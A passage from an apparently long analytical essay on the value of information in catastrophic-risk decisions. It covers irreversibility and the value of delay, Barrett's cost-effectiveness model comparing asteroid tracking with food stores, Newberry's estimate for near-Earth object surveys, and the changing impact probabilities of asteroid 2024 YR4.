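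Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version of this in 1984. Under their conditions, the marginal value of information is zero when the decision-maker has none. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* points out that, since free information never makes a decision-maker worse off, any information that is useful at all must bring increasing returns over some range. Suppose each percentage point of accuracy above 50% costs 0.05 units. A study with 55% accuracy would then cost 0.25 and be worth 0.12, and one with 60% accuracy would cost slightly more than it is worth. A study with 80% accuracy would cost 1.5 and be worth 4.3. A decision-maker who judged research by small, cheap studies would wrongly conclude that it wasn't worth buying.

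Researchers have debated how widely the theorem applies. Chade and Schlee (2002), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, point out that it assumes a finite number of states and possible results, which excludes most models of how much information to buy. They give conditions for a more general version. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A Tight Sufficient Condition for Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, find a condition on the research alone that makes its first increment worthless to everyone, whatever they have to decide.

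A more basic objection is that the result depends on how one measures the quantity of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far the posterior is expected to move from the prior. If the decision-maker can choose the most useful study of each size, the marginal value of information is positive at zero information and never rises as the quantity grows. The marginal value at zero is almost always zero if someone picks the least useful study of each size instead.

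A 1% chance of learning the true risk level is a small amount of information on Whitmeyer's measure, but it is worth 1% of the EVPI, even for the fixed programme. A small research budget may therefore do more good if it is spent on a study with a small chance of settling the question than on one that is sure to shift beliefs slightly.

### When uncertainty itself changes the best amount

The average-risk result holds for decision-makers who weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Some people think this weighting is wrong when the probabilities are in doubt. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out an alternative called the max-min rule. The decision-maker considers a range of priors, judges each option by the prior least favourable to it, and picks the option that does best on that test.

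Suppose they think any prior between 10% and 30% is defensible. Expected cost always rises with the probability that the risk is high, so they plan for 30% and spend 11.2 units instead of 7.3. If the range widens to between 0 and 40%, they spend 14.0. Both ranges are centered on 20%, so the extra spending comes only from their width. The rule is therefore sensitive to whose opinions count as defensible, since a single expert whose estimate is above the current range can raise spending, no matter how many others give lower estimates.

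Uncertainty can also matter when the unknown probability affects how long a disaster lasts. Suppose a disaster has begun and has some chance of ending each year. If that chance is 50%, the disaster lasts two years on average. If the chance is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, its average is still 50%, but the expected length is about 5.6 years, because a disaster with a 10% chance of ending each year lasts ten years on average.

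*Disasters with Unobservable Duration and Frequency* (Acharya, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) builds a model of the economy around this effect. The economy switches at random between normal times and disasters. People don't know how often disasters start or how quickly they end, so they estimate both rates from what they observe, using Bayes' rule. The longer a disaster has lasted, the longer they expect it to continue, because each month without an end is evidence that the rate of ending is low. When the standard deviation of their belief about the rate of ending is as large as their estimate of it, the expected length of the disaster is infinite. In a June 2020 Deutsche Bank survey, 4% of investors answered that it would take an infinite time to get an effective COVID-19 vaccine, which Acharya and colleagues argue can be rational.

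In the calibration, people choose how much to consume and how much to save. They lose an expected 4% of their wealth in each year of disaster, and their wealth otherwise grows by 4% a year with a volatility of 5%. Their dislike of risk is separate from their dislike of uneven consumption over time. The study expresses every benefit as the share of wealth people would pay for it.

In one case, people estimate that disasters end at a rate of 0.5 a year and begin at a rate of 0.01. If they knew both rates for certain, they would give up 8.7% of their wealth to end a disaster in progress. If the standard deviation of each belief equals the estimate, they would give up 30%. They would also pay 19% just to learn the true rates, even though the disaster would continue and the only benefit would be that they could stop saving as though it might never end.

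Acharya and colleagues conclude that resolving the uncertainty can be worth as much as ending the disaster, or more. At their baseline preferences, it is worth about half to three quarters as much when both figures assume the same uncertainty. It is worth more only when people strongly dislike uneven consumption. They would then pay 90% of their wealth for the information and 84% to end the disaster. These figures also assume extreme ignorance, where the disaster's expected length is infinite. When people know the rate of ending fairly well, the value of the information in the baseline case falls to about 2%.

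Before a disaster, the effect can reverse. A long quiet period is evidence that disasters are rare, and people who are very unsure of the rate put a lot of weight on the chance that none will ever come. In some cases they would pay up to 2% of their wealth to avoid learning how frequent disasters are. The proof that information can't have a negative value assumes that people maximise expected value, which people in this model don't do. Uncertainty can also leave them badly prepared. In one example, spending reduces the severity of disasters exponentially, much as $x$ reduces the risk above, but also has a small fixed cost. People with vague beliefs spend nothing, while those whose beliefs pass a certain precision spend over 2.25% of their wealth.

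### Waiting for the results

We have assumed so far that research takes no time. In practice, the risk continues while researchers work, and a catastrophe in the meantime is irreversible. But acting first can be irreversible too, because nobody can recover the money spent on a bunker that turns out to be unnecessary.

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying environmental decisions, such as whether to flood a valley for a dam. The valley would be lost for good, but a postponed dam can still be built later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that the chance to learn more is a reason to delay an irreversible choice. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by such a delay.

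For catastrophic risk, the argument can support either waiting or acting now. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) explains that a standard cost-benefit analysis is biased towards acting now when the cost of acting is irreversible, because it ignores the chance of learning later that the money was better left unspent. It is biased against acting now when the harm is irreversible.

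Pindyck's example is a $2 billion policy that would end emissions of a pollutant. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years people will learn whether each ton will do $10 or $30 of damage a year from then on, and the two are equally likely. Acting now has a net benefit of $0.5 billion, so a standard analysis would recommend it. But waiting ten years and then acting only if the damage is $30 saves $1.33 billion in expected spending and adds $1.24 billion in expected damage, so waiting is slightly better.

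Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If the pollutant decays at 1% a year instead of 2%, the harm is harder to undo, waiting costs $1.49 billion, and the government should act now. It should also act now if it could get back 90% of its spending on finding that the damage is low. If the damage will be either $0 or $40, waiting is better by $0.51 billion. The average damage is still $20, but the lower possible damage is smaller, and waiting helps only if the damage turns out low, because the government then avoids spending it would have regretted.

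Sims reports in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the irreversibility of spending often has the larger effect in environmental models. This is weak evidence about global catastrophes, because pollution usually does its damage gradually and a society that has waited too long can still respond, whereas a collapse of civilisation might leave nobody to respond.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result covers all-or-nothing investments and linear benefits. Economists have disagreed about whether it still holds when people can choose how much to invest. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that it usually does, and that earlier writers had mistaken sufficient conditions for necessary ones. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* agrees that the effect holds widely but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling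 to shift consumption between periods.

### A delay example

The effect does hold in the high-or-low example. Suppose the probabilities of 10% and 0.1% cover the next ten years, and that the catastrophe is equally likely to come in any of them. The prior is 20%. Research will reveal the true risk level after $t$ years, and the decision-maker can spend some money now and add more later, but can't get any back. (The calculation ignores interest, and the small saving if a catastrophe comes before the later spending.)

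A unit spent now is wasted only if the risk turns out to be low, because otherwise the decision-maker would have had to spend it later anyway. Its expected cost is therefore 0.8 units. In return, it removes about a tenth of the expected loss that later spending would not prevent. There is a 20% chance that the risk is high, in which case each unprotected year adds 10 units of loss, so a wait of $t$ years adds $2t$ units to the expected loss. The low level adds another 0.8 units over the whole decade, since later spending would never address it. Spending now is worthwhile only if $(2t + 0.8)/10$ is more than 0.8, which requires a wait of more than 3.6 years.

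| Time until the result | Spend now | Add later if the risk is high | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 7.3 | – | 17.3 |
| 1 year | 0 | 22.0 | 9.2 |
| 3 years | 0 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| 5 years | 3.0 | 13.1 | 15.6 |
| 7 years | 6.2 | 4.8 | 17.1 |

If the decision-maker will learn within three years whether the risk is high or low, they should do nothing until then, even though there is a one in five chance that it is high. Perfect information is worth less the later it arrives: 9.9 units if it comes at once, 8.1 after a year, 4.6 after three years and only 0.2 after seven, because most of the risk has passed by then.

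The government should hold back because the spending is irreversible. Suppose the programme is a food store, and the government could resell the food for half of what it paid if the risk turns out to be low. If research will reveal the risk in five years, it should spend 9.6 units now, compared with 3.0 if it could not resell the food. Even with no research coming, it would spend only 7.3 units on food it could not resell. Programmes that are easy to reverse are therefore good candidates for early action, even if they cost somewhat more.

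An imperfect study justifies a shorter wait than a perfect one. The 80% study is worth 4.3 units if its result comes at once and 3.0 if the decision-maker delays all spending for a year to see it. If the wait is longer than about three and a half years, they would do better to spend 7.3 units at the start and skip the research. Waiting even a year for the 60% study would leave them 0.56 units worse off than acting immediately. But they could spend 5.5 units now, run the study at the same time and add 3.7 units if the result is "high". Used this way, the study is worth about 0.17 units.

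All of this assumes that the risk continues during the wait. If the risk comes from something people have yet to do, such as switching on a particle collider or training a more powerful AI system, waiting postpones the risk too, and the loss from waiting is whatever good the activity would have done.

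## A model of asteroids, comets and nuclear war

The examples so far set the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000 units. Barrett built his model to value research on real risks without choosing a figure for this loss, because published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. Governments usually price deaths with a "value of a statistical life", which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Barrett thinks this may be inappropriate when billions of people could die.

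Other analysts put a monetary value on reducing risk. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses a value of $7 million per life and a discount rate of 3% a year. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) also converts the benefits to money, so that people can compare them with other uses of the money.

Barrett instead ranks programmes by how much they reduce the yearly probability of catastrophe per dollar. Conservationists use a similar ratio to avoid putting a dollar value on a species. *How to Decide Whether to Move Species Threatened by Climate Change* recommends dividing each project's expected benefit, measured in any unit, by its cost.

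### Deriving the formula

Let $p_0$ be the yearly probability of a global catastrophe if nobody does anything new, $p_i$ the probability with programme $i$, and $c_i$ the cost of that programme. If a catastrophe causes a loss of $X$, the programme's cost-effectiveness is

$$CE_i = \frac{p_0 - p_i}{c_i}\,X$$

Barrett assumes that $X$ is the same for every catastrophe, so he drops it because it has no effect on the ranking. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, acknowledge two problems with this step. Some catastrophes are much worse than others, and it isn't clear that $X$ cancels if it is infinite.

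The decision-maker picks the programme with the highest cost-effectiveness, which Barrett calls $s$. The superscripts $b$ and $a$ mean "before research" and "after research", so $s^b$ is the default choice and $s^a$ is the choice made with the results. The default choice reduces the probability by $\Delta^b = p_0^b - p_s^b$, and the later choice reduces it by $\Delta^a$. Their costs are $c^b$ and $c^a$.

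Now let $w$ be the most the decision-maker should pay for the research. At that price, the chosen programme and the research together are exactly as cost-effective as the default was alone:

$$E\!\left[\frac{\Delta^b}{c^b}\right] = E\!\left[\frac{\Delta^a}{c^a + w}\right]$$

Barrett then replaces each average of a ratio with a ratio of averages:

$$\frac{E[\Delta^b]}{E[c^b]} = \frac{E[\Delta^a]}{E[c^a] + E[w]}$$

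Solving for $E[w]$ and putting everything back inside one average gives his formula for the cost-effectiveness-based expected value of perfect information, or CEEVPI:

$$\text{CEEVPI} = E\!\left[c^b\,\frac{\Delta^a}{\Delta^b} - c^a\right]$$

The first term is what the new choice's risk reduction would have cost at the default's rate, and the second is the new choice's actual cost. For example, Baum writes in *May Newsletter* that if research shows a $20 million project would achieve the same 1% risk reduction as a $25 million one, the research is worth $5 million.

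### The inputs

The model includes three risks: bright asteroids and comets, dark asteroids and comets, and nuclear war. Astronomers can see the bright objects long before an impact. The dark ones, which Barrett calls Damocloids, reflect so little light that telescopes may miss them until they are heading for the Earth.

Barrett describes each risk with a probability distribution. A uniform distribution makes every value between two limits equally likely. A triangular distribution is defined by its lowest, most likely and highest values, and its mean is the average of the three.

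| Risk | Yearly probability of global catastrophe | Mean, in chances per million |
|---|---|---|
| Visible objects | Triangular(0.5, 1, 2) × 0.15 / 300,000 | 0.58 |
| Dark comets | Triangular(0.5, 1, 2) × Uniform(0, 4) / 300,000 | 7.8 |
| Nuclear war | Triangular(0, 0.0001, 0.001) | 367 |

The 300,000 is Barrett's estimate of the years between impacts by objects at least a kilometre across. The 0.15 is the share of visible objects he assumes astronomers have yet to find. For dark comets, he relies on the astronomer William Napier, who wrote that the hazard could be negligible or could more than double the risk from the objects we see. Barrett calls the nuclear war figure "extremely simple" and bases it loosely on earlier studies.

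One programme tracks asteroids and pushes dangerous ones off course. It costs $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion in total, and helps only against visible objects. The other provides a year's food for seven billion people. At 70 cents per person per day, it costs about $1,800 billion, and it helps against all three risks. Barrett assumes that each programme removes between 10% and 90% of any risk it addresses, with every value in that range equally likely.

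The model draws 10,000 sets of values from these distributions. Barrett presents it as an illustration. He notes that more recent surveys have often lowered the estimated risk of impacts, and that food stores would also help in a pandemic, a benefit the model leaves out.

### The effect of including nuclear war

The average results are easy to reproduce by hand. On average, tracking removes half of a 0.58-in-a-million chance, or 0.29 in a million. Dividing by $7.5 billion gives a reduction of about $4 \times 10^{-17}$ per dollar. The same method gives the other rows, and all three match Barrett's published averages. The last column restates the results as prices, which are easier to read.

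| Programme and risks included | Average reduction, in chances per million a year | Reduction per dollar | Cost of a one-in-a-million reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 0.29 | $4 \times 10^{-17}$ | $26 billion |
| Food, with nuclear war | 188 | $1 \times 10^{-16}$ | $9.6 billion |
| Food, without nuclear war | 4.2 | $2 \times 10^{-18}$ | $431 billion |

If the analysis includes nuclear war, food is the default choice, with a 0.8 probability of being the more cost-effective programme. If it leaves nuclear war out, tracking is the default, with a 0.999 probability. Barrett puts the value of perfect information at $2 billion in the first case and $400 million in the second.

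An agency that studied only asteroids and comets would therefore reject food storage as far too expensive, while one that also considered nuclear war would choose it. This is Barrett's main argument for analysing global risks together, and it doesn't depend on his exact figure for nuclear war. Storing food becomes a better choice than tracking once the yearly probability of a catastrophic nuclear war exceeds about 0.013%, and Barrett's mean estimate is 0.037%. The forecasts in *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* imply between 0.04% and 0.07% a year from 2030 to 2100. *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States* (2017) assumes a 0.3% yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war and a 20% chance that such a war would cause mass starvation in the United States, which gives a 0.06% yearly chance of a war that does so.

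Economists have another reason to consider the risks together. According to a research summary by the American Economic Association, Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue that each possible catastrophe is a background risk that affects which other risks are worth taking. But *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* finds that most cost-benefit studies in the field still cover a single risk.

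### Can research have value if the choice stays the same?

Barrett writes that research can have positive value even if the best programme is expected to stay the same afterwards, provided the research is cheap and reduces uncertainty enough. This conflicts with the rule that information has value only if it could change the decision.

If tracking is the only programme available, the decision-maker will choose it whatever research finds, so the research should be worth nothing. In this case, the formula gives zero if $\Delta^a$ and $\Delta^b$ are the same number in each draw, because the cost of tracking then cancels. It also gives zero if $\Delta^b$ is fixed at its average, because the results of research must average out to what the decision-maker expected beforehand. But if $\Delta^a$ and $\Delta^b$ were drawn separately from the same distribution, the formula would wrongly value the research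 at $3.6 billion. The average of $1/\Delta^b$ is larger than one divided by the average of $\Delta^b$, so the fraction would average about 1.48 instead of 1.

The problem starts when Barrett replaces the averages of ratios with ratios of averages. He justifies this by saying that the operations are linear and that costs are uncorrelated with probabilities, but division isn't linear. Each programme has a fixed cost in the example, but the cost of the *chosen* programme is either $7.5 billion or $1,800 billion, depending on which one the sampled probabilities favour, so it is correlated with the risk reduction.

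Health economists have debated which average to use. *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty* (Stinnett and Paltiel, 1997) concludes that analysts should divide the average cost by the average effect, because averaging the ratios is inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* gives the example of a $10,000 project that is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. Dividing the cost by the average of 100 lives gives $100 per life, but averaging the three possible costs per life gives about $3,400.

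The post first recommended always using the ratio of averages, but this recommendation changed after commenters objected. If a donor has a fixed budget and can repeat a project whose cost is uncertain, a low cost allows many more repetitions, and the average effect per dollar is the right measure. Barrett's programmes are single projects with fixed costs, so the ratio of averages suits them better.

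The choice makes a very large difference here. Barrett's published figures come from comparing the programmes within each draw. Repeating that calculation with his distributions gives about $2.3 billion with nuclear war and $370 million without it, close to his $2 billion and $400 million. In this calculation, a draw contributes zero whenever the default remains the best programme. His results are therefore consistent with the usual rule, although his description of the formula is not.

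The ratio of averages from the middle of his derivation gives about $300 billion with nuclear war and *minus* $1.4 billion without it. With nuclear war, the decision-maker learns in about 23% of draws that tracking is more cost-effective than food, and switches to it. This saves about $414 billion on average across all draws and gives up only 6.5% of the average risk reduction. Without nuclear war, the decision-maker switches from tracking to food in 0.1% of draws. This adds $1.8 billion to average spending, for a risk reduction that tracking would normally provide for about $0.35 billion.

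The second figure is negative because a decision-maker following Barrett's rule can't ignore the information. They must buy whichever programme has the higher ratio in each draw, even when both are poor value.

### The ten draws behind the $400 million

Without nuclear war, food is the better programme in only about ten of the 10,000 draws, a probability of 0.001. The whole $400 million comes from those draws, which average about $400 billion each. Another run might easily produce seven or thirteen such draws.

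Food does better than its own average in all of these draws, but it can beat tracking only when tracking also does unusually badly. Even with every input at the value most favourable to it, food would reduce the risk from asteroids and comets by $1.4 \times 10^{-17}$ per dollar, about a third of tracking's average.

The result is therefore very sensitive to the minimum effectiveness assumed for tracking. Barrett assumes that tracking removes at least 10% of the risk from visible objects. He acknowledges that this minimum might seem low, but argues that the objects still undiscovered may be harder to find. If the minimum were 20%, food would be the better option in about one draw in 50,000, and the value of perfect information would fall from $400 million to about $3 million.

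A reviewer raised a similar concern about a later study, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, which compares foods that can be produced without sunlight with work on AI safety. In a review listed on Sciety, the reviewer pointed out that a mediocre case for the foods could look excellent beside a very poor case for the alternative. The authors replied that they meant to encourage investment in the foods, not to divert money from AI safety.

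### Doing nothing can never win

In Barrett's model, doing nothing has a cost-effectiveness of zero. Both programmes always reduce some risk, so doing nothing never ranks first, however little they achieve for the money. Discovering that neither programme is worth funding therefore has no value in the model. In the high-or-low tree, that discovery was the main benefit of research for anyone whose default was to fund.

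Including that possibility requires a price for reducing the risk. Health economists set a price for a unit of benefit, multiply the benefit by that price and subtract the cost. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* gives the usual figure in the United Kingdom as £20,000 to £30,000 for an extra year of life in good health. The equivalent here is what society would pay to reduce the yearly probability of catastrophe by one in a million. Barrett is right that nobody agrees on this amount, but an analyst can calculate the EVPI at several prices without picking one.

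The next table does this with Barrett's distributions. The break-even price, at which the default programme is only just worth its cost, is $9.6 billion for food when the analysis includes nuclear war and $26 billion for tracking when it doesn't.

| | With nuclear war | Without nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett's figure, with no price | $2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| EVPI at the break-even price | about $570 billion | about $1.7 billion |
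| EVPI at twice the break-even price | about $260 billion | about $0.5 billion |

When nuclear war is included, perfect information could be worth hundreds of times Barrett's figure to a government near the break-even price, because the government might learn that it doesn't need to spend $1,800 billion on food. As in the high-or-low tree, the EVPI is highest at the break-even point. It becomes small for a government that would pay so much to avoid catastrophe that almost no finding would dissuade it from buying the food.

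Putting a price on a catastrophe also helps show whether the programmes are worth funding at all. Thirty years of tracking would have about a nine in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe. If a catastrophe costs $10 billion, the lowest figure Barrett cites, the expected benefit is less than $90,000, for a programme costing $7.5 billion. Tracking would pay for itself only if a catastrophe cost more than about $860 trillion, ignoring discounting and any benefit from preventing smaller impacts. Barrett writes that even the low end of the published range suggests spending heavily on global risks, but his own inputs don't support that for this programme. However, the $10 billion may not be a serious estimate of the harm. Barrett takes it from a 2008 book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, and Baum and Barrett report that the book sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at between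 $1 billion and $1 trillion in damage.

### Scale, budgets and timing

Ranking by cost-effectiveness ignores how much a programme achieves in total. With nuclear war included, the food store reduces the yearly risk on average by about 640 times as much as tracking does. If research then showed that tracking was slightly more cost-effective, following Barrett's rule would mean replacing the food store with tracking, which would leave most of the risk in place. The rule would not favour funding both, because a combination can't be more cost-effective than the better of the two programmes.

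Barrett proposes a series of decisions in which the decision-maker funds the most cost-effective programme first, then the next, until the money runs out or the risk is low enough. He says this is roughly consistent with his framework, although the formula assumes that budgets are not a constraint.

Baum and Barrett call the budget problem a "knapsack problem", which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a limited space. Taking the best item per dollar first doesn't always solve it. Suppose the budget is exactly $1,800 billion and the analysis leaves out nuclear war. Tracking ranks first and uses $7.5 billion, so the decision-maker can no longer afford the food. Buying the food instead would have reduced the risk about 14 times as much.

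Barrett also concedes that no single well-funded body is responsible for reducing global risks. The space agency that would track asteroids, for example, has no mandate to store grain. He thinks a joint analysis could still persuade governments to move money between agencies and help foundations and researchers choose what to work on.

The model also compares the costs of tracking and food with the risk reduction in one year, although the tracking cost covers 30 years and the food is a single purchase. Barrett treats the yearly probabilities as constant and suggests that analysts could build time into the inputs, for instance by giving more credit to programmes that start sooner.

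How Barrett counts the cost of food may matter more. He points out that stored food keeps most of its value, because people can eat it when new stock replaces it, yet he counts the full purchase price as a cost. If the net cost were below about $107 billion, or 6% of that price, food would be more cost-effective than tracking even without nuclear war. The net cost would include storage and interest, so it might well be higher.

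### From perfect information to a real study

Barrett's figures are for learning every uncertain input at once. A single study would address only one or two of them, and some of those turn out not to matter. The frequency of dark comets is one of the model's largest unknowns, for example, but learning it would never change which programme is more cost-effective on average. Even if a dark comet struck every 37,500 years, the highest rate Barrett allows, tracking would still win without nuclear war. If the rate were zero, food would still win with it. (A survey that found individual comets might also make it possible to deflect them, which the model doesn't count.)

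Learning the probability of nuclear war would be more useful, because there is about a 16% chance that it is low enough to make tracking the better choice. Learning how effective stored food would be after a nuclear war has about a 10% chance of changing the choice.

To calculate the expected value of imperfect information (EVII), Barrett says, the model would need an extra step that simulates what the decision-maker would believe after an imperfect study. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains how to do this:

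1. Draw a set of true values for the inputs, as Barrett's model already does.
2. Simulate the data that the study would produce if those values were true, including its errors.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, then use regression to estimate each programme's expected net benefit from the simulated data.
4. Choose the best programme for each simulated result, average the net benefits, and subtract the value of the default.

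The second step requires a statistical model of the study. For a survey of dark comets, an analyst could estimate how many comets a telescope would probably find for each possible frequency of comets. It is much harder to predict what a study of nuclear war would report if the true yearly probability were 0.01%, or how different its report would be at 0.05%. The guide's method also requires a net benefit for each programme, which means putting a price on reducing the risk.

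## Asteroid surveys and the case of 2024 YR4

Asteroids are much easier to study than nuclear war, because gravity almost completely determines their paths. With enough observations, astronomers can usually tell whether an asteroid will hit the Earth on a given date, often decades ahead. This gives them close to perfect information about the event.

Surveys can still miss an asteroid. False alarms are less of a problem, because astronomers keep watching any asteroid that looks dangerous, and the extra data almost always rule out an impact before anyone pays for a mission to deflect it. As in the high-or-low tree, if the default is to do nothing, a survey without false alarms loses value in proportion to its misses. If all large asteroids are equally likely to hit Earth, a survey that tracks 95% of them is worth 95% as much as one that tracks them all.

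### What the search for large asteroids was worth

*How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry 2021) estimates the value of the Spaceguard programmes, which have searched since the mid-1990s for asteroids whose orbits bring them close to Earth. Barrett's model combined tracking and deflection in one programme, but Newberry counts only the cost of detection and asks how much it would have been worth paying to learn the results.

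Let $C$ be the cost of the search, $P$ the probability of a catastrophic impact in the next century, $D$ the expected number of deaths from one, and $A$ the chance that early warning would avert them. Then

$$\text{cost per life saved} = \frac{C}{P \times D \times A}$$

Newberry puts the cost at $600 million. Judging by the record of past impacts, the probability of an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide hitting Earth is about 1 in 5,000 per century. In 1992 NASA estimated that such an impact could kill a quarter of humanity, which Newberry takes to be 1.9 billion people. Newberry sets the chance that a warning would avert the deaths at 1 in 20.

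With these figures, impacts would kill an average of 380,000 people in the century. Warning would save a twentieth of them, or 19,000, at a cost of about $31,600 each. The search was well worth its cost by the standard of governments, which often value a statistical life at around $9 million. The most effective charities cost less, and Newberry says they can save a life for about $3,500.

The search's whole expected benefit comes from the 1 case in 5,000 in which it finds a large asteroid on course for the Earth and saves an average of 95 million people. The real surveys have found no such asteroid, so they have not saved anyone from a large impact. They were still worth paying for, because nobody knew beforehand what they would find. For the same reason, Newberry's figure of 1 in 5,000 leaves out what the surveys discovered.

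The formula also leaves out the cost of responding to a warning, but even a $100 billion response would add only $20 million to the expected cost, because the chance of needing it is 1 in 5,000. Without a survey, people would have to pay for protection whether or not an asteroid was coming. If a government had already been paying for protection, for example by keeping a deflection spacecraft ready to launch, finding no asteroid would also have been valuable, because the government could have stopped paying.

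### A warning is worth only what people can do with it

The 1 in 20 figure is a placeholder. Newberry had little evidence about how well people could deflect a large asteroid or survive its impact, and was wary of discussing deflection in detail because the knowledge might be dangerous. With the other inputs unchanged, the cost is about $1,580 per life if warning always averts the deaths, and more if warning is less effective.

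| Chance that warning averts the deaths | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 380,000 | $1,580 |
| 50% | 190,000 | $3,160 |
| 5% (Newberry's figure) | 19,000 | $31,600 |
| 1% | 3,800 | $158,000 |
| 0.1% | 380 | $1.6 million |
| 0 | 0 | – |

At $9 million per life, the search was worth its cost if warning had at least a 1 in 5,700 chance of averting the deaths. For the search to match charities that save a life for $3,500, that chance would have to be about 45%. The placeholder for this chance therefore matters little to a government using the usual value of a statistical life, but it matters a great deal to a donor choosing between asteroid searches and malaria nets.

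Surveys and deflection technology make each other more valuable. Even a perfect survey has no value unless someone can act on its findings, and deflecting an asteroid requires knowing where to send the spacecraft. Since Newberry wrote, NASA's DART mission has changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. That asteroid was only about 160 metres wide, and one a kilometre wide would be hundreds of times heavier.

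Newberry makes a separate estimate for asteroids at least 10 kilometres wide. The chance of such an impact is about 1 in 1.5 million per century, and Newberry assumes that an impact would have at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction. If the future would otherwise contain $10^{14}$ people, the search cost about $18,000 per life saved. If people could spread through the solar system, the future might contain $10^{27}$ people, and each dollar would save about 500 million lives. The difference comes entirely from the assumed future population, and Newberry calls the estimate a tentative upper bound.

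### Why further searching is worth less

By 2021, astronomers had tracked over 95% of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of those was on course to hit the Earth. If the undiscovered 5% account for 5% of the original risk, the remaining probability of an impact is 1 in 100,000 per century. This is close to the estimate of 1 in 120,000 that Newberry takes from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. The surveys lowered the probability by showing that the asteroids they found would miss.

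Newberry guesses that finding the rest would cost another $1.2 billion. The remaining risk is about 16,000 expected deaths over the century, so the search would cost $75,000 per life saved if every warning averted the deaths. If a warning has only a 1 in 20 chance of averting them, as assumed for the earlier search, the cost rises to about $1.5 million per life. That is 48 times the earlier search's cost per life, because this search would cost twice as much and address a 24th of the risk. It might still be worth funding if a life is valued at $9 million, but the case is much weaker than Newberry's figure suggests.

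If the best models of the asteroid population are right, astronomers have already tracked every asteroid wider than a kilometre. The remaining risk comes from the chance that the models are wrong and some have been missed. Comets may pose a similar risk, again about 1 in 120,000, but a survey of them would cost more because they spend little time near the Sun and are very hard to detect elsewhere.

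The number of known near-Earth asteroids grew from about 20,000 in 2019 to more than 37,000 in early 2025, according to The Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* Most of the new discoveries are small, so the count doesn't show how complete the search is. Paul Chodas, who directs NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, told Michigan Public (2025) that astronomers had already identified most of the really big objects that might hit the Earth. Two new observatories, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's NEO Surveyor, due for launch in 2027, should find hundreds of thousands more asteroids. According to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026), attention has shifted to smaller asteroids, which hit more often and do regional damage. Some of the $600 million was probably spent on finding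 these smaller asteroids, so Newberry may overstate what it cost to find the large ones.

### A 3% chance of hitting the Earth

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile belonging to the ATLAS survey spotted 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. It could have devastated a city but was far too small to threaten civilisation. The case is useful here because astronomers published the probability of an impact as it changed and forecast how it might change next.

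Astronomers can't measure an asteroid's orbit exactly, so they calculate which orbits fit the observations and how well each one fits. They then simulate thousands of these orbits and count how many end in an impact. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025), for example, describes a simulation of 10,000 possible orbits of 2024 YR4, of which about 4.1% ended in an impact with the Moon.

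| Date | Probability of hitting the Earth in 2032 | Probability of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | – |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | – |
| Late February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| After May 2025 | 0 | 4.3% |
| March 2026 | 0 | 0 |

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) put the probability of impact at 1.3% in its official warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). The probability later rose to 3.1%, which Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* describes as the highest that any asteroid had reached. The European Space Agency's (ESA) estimate peaked at 2.8%. Observations by the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the probability the next day, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025)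 ended the alert on 24 February.

*Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) records 504 observations reported by 63 observing stations in less than six months. Astronomers also searched old images for chance sightings of the asteroid. This had worked for Apophis, a much larger asteroid whose impact probability reached almost 3% in late 2004. That alert ended within days, when astronomers found images taken three months before Apophis was discovered.

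The search for old images of 2024 YR4 was less conclusive. Four images taken in Arizona in September 2016 covered about 30% of the asteroid's possible positions, including where it would have been if it were going to hit the Earth. Nobody found it in them, but it would have been barely bright enough to show up, so Micheli and colleagues rightly did not treat its absence as proof that it would miss. If the images had an even chance of showing the asteroid when it was in view, finding nothing would lower an impact probability of 3% only to about 1.8%.

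### Why the probability can rise before it falls

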